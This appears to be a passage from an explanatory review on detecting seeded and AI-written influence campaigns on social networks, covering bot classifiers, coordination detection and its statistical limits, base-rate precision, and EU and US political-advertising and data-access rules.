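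Puelma Touzel and colleagues respond to the related worry that research on manipulation helps manipulators. They argue that attackers can already try any strategy on real people, while researchers developing defences cannot, and that simulations reduce this imbalance. This is a good reason to test defences on artificial agents, but it does not justify steering real voters' opinions.

Defenders may also need less personal information than attackers. Wilder and Vorobeychik's defender did almost as well with probabilities of voters' preferences as with the exact preferences. An election authority might therefore use published results from past elections and audience figures for each channel to choose which channels to protect, without keeping records on individual voters.

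## Detecting seeded campaigns and regulating them

A platform can act against an attacker's seeds only if it can tell them apart from other users. On the Twitter network about masks, 17 seeds among 2.3 million users were enough to win the simulated contest. If the attacker recruits real people, they have genuine histories and friends, and may sincerely support the candidate. A paid post can look like an unpaid one. Well-chosen seeds may also be only loosely connected to one another, because the greedy algorithm favours seeds whose contacts the others don't already reach.

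Seeded campaigns still leave some traces. Accounts that follow the same script may resemble each other more than they would by chance, and a faked opinion may not fit what else is known about the person expressing it. Payments leave records, though often not on the platform.

Invented accounts also tend to have unusual histories. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or automated. One classifier used only features such as an account's age and number of followers. It rated a random bot as more likely to be automated than a random human 97.7% of the time, a measure called the *AUC*, on which guessing scores 50%. One that used only text scored 83%. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, found that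 genuine accounts change their habits moderately over time, while some bots hardly change and others change abruptly. Neither method would catch a recruited nurse, because her account is genuine.

### Inferring who misstates an opinion

Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, look for manipulation in the opinions themselves. In their model, some users of a Friedkin-Johnsen network act as if they held different private opinions. By exaggerating, they can pull their friends towards what they really think. Several users may do this at once, for opposing causes.

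Suppose user i has a true private opinion s_i and expresses z_i once opinions have settled. Her cost, the discomfort of disagreeing with friends and departing from her true view, is

(1 − d_i) × [sum over friends j of w_ij (z_i − z_j)²] + d_i (z_i − s_i)²,

where d_i is her stubbornness, here measured against a single link of strength 1. A strategic user picks the false private opinion that minimises this cost, given what the other strategic users pick. The Nash equilibrium is the solution of a system of linear equations, one for each strategic user, so a computer can find it quickly.

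Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, have private opinions of 0 and 1 and stubbornness 0.5. The table shows what happens when one or both of them misreport.

| | Both honest | Only Ben misreports | Both misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's claimed private opinion | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Ben's claimed private opinion | 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Ana's expressed opinion | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Ben's expressed opinion | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
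| Ana's cost | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben's cost | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Ben gains by exaggerating alone, but when Ana exaggerates too, both end up worse off than if they had been honest. Jalan and Papachristou define the *price of misreporting* as the ratio of total cost with misreporting to total cost without it, which is 1.41 in this example.

They also give an upper limit for this ratio when everyone misreports and all users are equally stubborn:

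(λ + 4a)(λ + a)² / a⁵, where a = d / (1 − d).

The number λ depends on the network. If all links have strength 1, it is at most twice the largest number of links anyone has. For Ana and Ben it is 2, so the limit is 54, far above the actual ratio of 1.41. The formula fails for very stubborn users. If Ana and Ben both have stubbornness 10/11, it gives a limit of 0.06, but solving the game gives a ratio of 1.01.

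Jalan and Papachristou ran the game on networks of Twitter users, Reddit users and political blogs, with 548 to 1,490 members. They report that misreporting by the most central 1% of members (6 to 15) can change the outcome by several orders of magnitude. The effect is this large partly because the model lets people claim any number as their opinion, however extreme. Adding more manipulators sometimes reduced disagreement, because they offset one another.

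A platform that knows the links, everyone's stubbornness and the opinions people express can work backwards to the private opinion that each user claims:

claimed opinion = z_i + [(1 − d_i) / d_i] × [sum over friends j of w_ij (z_i − z_j)].

When both misreport, the calculation correctly gives Ben's claimed opinion as 0.75 + (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.25. The platform then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the average claimed opinion differs from the average it expects from past data. In simulations on the Twitter and Reddit networks, the test raised no false alarms and missed no manipulation at the 5% significance level. But Jalan and Papachristou gave the test the true network, stubbornness values and average opinion.

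The test also uses only the average, so opposing manipulators can cancel each other out and go undetected. Ana's −0.25 and Ben's 1.25 average 0.5, the same as their honest opinions. A real shift in public opinion since the platform collected its past data would look like manipulation.

Identifying the manipulators takes more information. The second algorithm predicts each user's private opinion from features such as location or community, using a regression that tolerates some false data. It then flags the users whose claimed opinions are furthest from the prediction. The guarantee requires that these features fully determine honest opinions, that the platform knows how many manipulators there are, and that there are few of them. With two communities of nearly equal size, fewer than one user in 33 can be a manipulator. Jalan and Papachristou report high accuracy even when 5–20% of users misreported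 their opinions. In one of the tests on political blogs, however, the feature was the blog's political label, which also defined its true opinion.

A paid seed who sincerely supports the candidate is stating her real opinion, so this method cannot detect her. It may instead wrongly flag someone whose honest opinion differs from that of most similar people.

### Finding accounts that act together

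Most detection research looks for coordinated groups and ignores what individual users believe. But coordination is often innocent, and detecting it does not show whether the participants are authentic or whether they do harm. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, treat these as separate questions. Participants in the Arab Spring, for example, hid their identities to escape surveillance, so their coordination was inauthentic but largely harmless.

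The network methods in their survey have four steps:

1. Choose which users to examine, often the most active.
2. Link users who did the same thing, such as sharing the same web address.
3. Remove weak links.
4. Search the remaining network for tightly connected clusters.

The weights of the links matter most, since millions of strangers share the same popular posts. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, count each shared item as

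e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1),

where Δt is the time between the two users' actions, n is the number of users who shared the item, and β sets how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose it halves every hour. Two users who share an address one hour apart, when only one other person shared it, add 0.25 to their link. Two who share a viral address at the same moment as 999 others add only 0.001.

Very active users can still look suspicious by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each pair of accounts with simulated pairs that are equally active but choose items at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity of these random pairs rose from about 0.2 for accounts that used ten hashtags to above 0.9 for those that used 500. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance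 would produce that much overlap less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of this method on nine operations that Twitter had identified. The best version had an average AUC of about 75%, but results ranged from nearly perfect for a Venezuelan operation to 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The scores also leave out about half of the campaign accounts, because only 4,937 of the 9,822 had posted enough for the method to use.

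### When a group is too small to find

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, ask when detection is possible at all. They give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. Independent pairs score 0 on average, and pairs from a coordinated group score μ on average. For a small group of k accounts among n, no method is reliable if μ is below roughly

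√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

Below this limit, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed group add up to at least 0.34 for any test. Just above it, detection might require checking every possible group, which is impractical. The fast method they analyse for small groups works only if μ exceeds √n / (k − 1). The two limits for a million accounts are as follows.

| Accounts in the group | No method works below | The fast method works above |
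|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.0 |

A score of 1 means that two accounts would be this close by chance about one time in seven, and a score of 10 means one time in 60,000. To detect 17 seeds on the mask network, the fast method would need an average score of about 96, but Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä cap all scores at 20. These limits assume that every pair has a score and that the search covers the whole network. An investigator who can narrow the search to a few thousand accounts has a much better chance of finding the seeds.

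They then applied a fast method to 26 labelled operations. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, and *recall* is the share of the campaign's accounts that the method flags. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only when both are high. Even when they told the method how many campaign accounts to look for, and the theory classed detection as easy, the median F1 score was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on how they modelled chance, and median recall was 34–38%. In the other cases, the median F1 score was at most 0.04.

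Even when evidence from all types of action was combined, median precision was only between 4% and 22%, so most of the flagged accounts were genuine. A dense cluster is also weak evidence that its accounts belong to a campaign. Under one model of chance, 51 cases fell below the theoretical limit. One method found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them, but only 15 of those clusters contained more campaign accounts than a random selection would.

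Platforms had already caught all of these operations. Campaigns that hide better are missing from the data, so detectors probably do worse against them.

### How many genuine users would be flagged?

Katyal's best classifier combined account history with text. It had a precision of 94% and a recall of 90%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the humans. But 43% of the accounts in the test were bots. On a real platform the share is usually far lower, and precision falls with it:

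precision = (p × recall) / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate],

where p is the share of accounts that belong to the campaign. The table applies this to a million accounts, assuming that the error rates stay the same.

| Campaign accounts | Correctly flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 40,500 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 44,550 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 44,955 | 2% |
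| 100 | 90 | 44,996 | 0.2% |

With 1,000 campaign accounts, about 49 of every 50 flagged users are genuine. Spending five minutes on each flagged account would take around 3,800 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%, a fiftieth of its present value. To reach the same proportion with 17 seeds among 2.3 million users, the rate would have to be about one in 150,000.

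*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of false news on Twitter, reports a similar result for Botometer, a widely used bot detector. A manual check of all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4, a common cut-off, found only 11 suspected bots.

A detector with low precision can still give investigators a better place to start. In the example with 1,000 campaign accounts, such accounts make up 0.1% of all users but 2% of those flagged. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about detectors of AI-generated images, and recommends using them to trigger closer review. Suspending every flagged account during an election would silence tens of thousands of genuine voters.

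### Campaigns written by AI

Readers cannot be expected to spot AI-written posts. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites evidence that people recognise AI-generated text only 50–52% of the time and adds that automated detection is unreliable for short texts.

Groups of AI-run accounts may be easier to recognise than individual ones. Ariyarathne and colleagues examined 1,140 accounts from a network that used ChatGPT to promote scams. The accounts could look normal individually but behaved very much alike.

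In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on AI-written campaigns whose members they knew. They took real data from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran and added invented channels that promoted fictional stories. Detectors that looked for surface similarities worked on some campaigns and failed on others. Detectors that compared the meaning of posts worked much better, identifying every campaign that posted its message often, even across languages, and wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of genuine channels.

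The detector did worse on quiet campaigns. To catch 80% of the channels in one of them, it also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 genuine ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 wrong ones. It wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. But an election authority that relied on such a detector could end up investigating one political side far more than another.

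Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulation where AI agents played the genuine channels. Every detector failed there, because the agents' posts were about 40 times more alike than those of real channels. When ordinary agents could read the campaign's posts, some repeated its stories in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as campaign members. This is a serious problem for finding seeds, because a successful seed makes other people sound like the campaign.

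### Rules on political money and disclosure

Investigators can trace payments to seeds even when the seeds don't behave alike. Suppose candidate C's campaign pays Maya, the nurse from the earlier example, by bank transfer to praise C online. On the platform, her post looks ordinary, but the bank has a record of the payment, and the campaign's accountant may have one too.

The European Union's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers paid messages meant to influence a vote, including those by influencers, but not opinions people express in a personal capacity. An advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and leads to further details, including how much the sponsor paid. The regulation bars most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election.

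Maya's post would therefore need a label, whatever form her payment took. But the platform relies on her or the campaign to declare the payment, and neither will if the aim is secrecy. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to decide who sees an online political advertisement. This restriction fits seeding poorly, because the attacker chooses who posts, and Maya's friends see her post in the usual way. General data-protection law would still restrict an attacker who compiled records of people's political opinions.

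Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect. This may make influencers more attractive to campaigns that can no longer buy space openly.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections, including risks from fake accounts. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines also recommend giving influencers a way to label paid political posts. The act does not require a platform to find every seed, and a company could reasonably say that it could not see Maya's bank transfer. It would have a weaker excuse for missing payments made through its own service, such as most of those alleged in the Romanian case.

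American federal law bans foreign nationals from spending money on elections and requires campaigns to report what they spend. It generally does not require influencers to tell their audiences that a campaign has paid them. The Federal Election Commission's 2022 rule on internet advertising requires a disclaimer on messages placed for a fee on someone else's website or app. The commission dropped wording from the draft that would have extended the requirement to messages promoted for a fee. In May 2025, it lost the quorum it needs to make rules or impose penalties. The Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on paid endorsements cover products and services, not candidates.

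California and Texas go further and require disclosure of certain paid political posts. Elsewhere, a voter who wanted to know about Maya's payment would have to search the campaign's spending reports. If the campaign had hired her through an agency, the reports might name only the agency. If the money came from a non-profit that keeps its donors secret, the voter might never learn who funded the payment.

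Disclosure rules make it an offence to conceal a payment and give investigators grounds to demand records, though the rules alone cannot reveal a secret payment. They are also better suited than statistical detection to small groups of seeds, because a single contract or witness can expose a payment to one person. They help much less against accounts run by AI, because those accounts don't have to be paid.

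### Can researchers still get the data?

Many of the studies above rely on old Twitter data. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Telegram still allows researchers to collect posts from public channels, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, but it publishes no data on the operations it removes. Researchers can therefore look for suspicious groups there but have few confirmed cases to check their results against.

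The Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. They can request public data, and since 29 October 2025 those approved by a national regulator can also apply for non-public data. The research must concern risks to the EU, so the right does not cover a study only about an American election. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

Researchers have found this right difficult to use. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. In December 2025, it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. Even full access would not reveal payments made outside the platform. To study paid seeds, researchers would need to match platform data with the financial records that prosecutors obtain, and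 the act gives researchers no right to those records.
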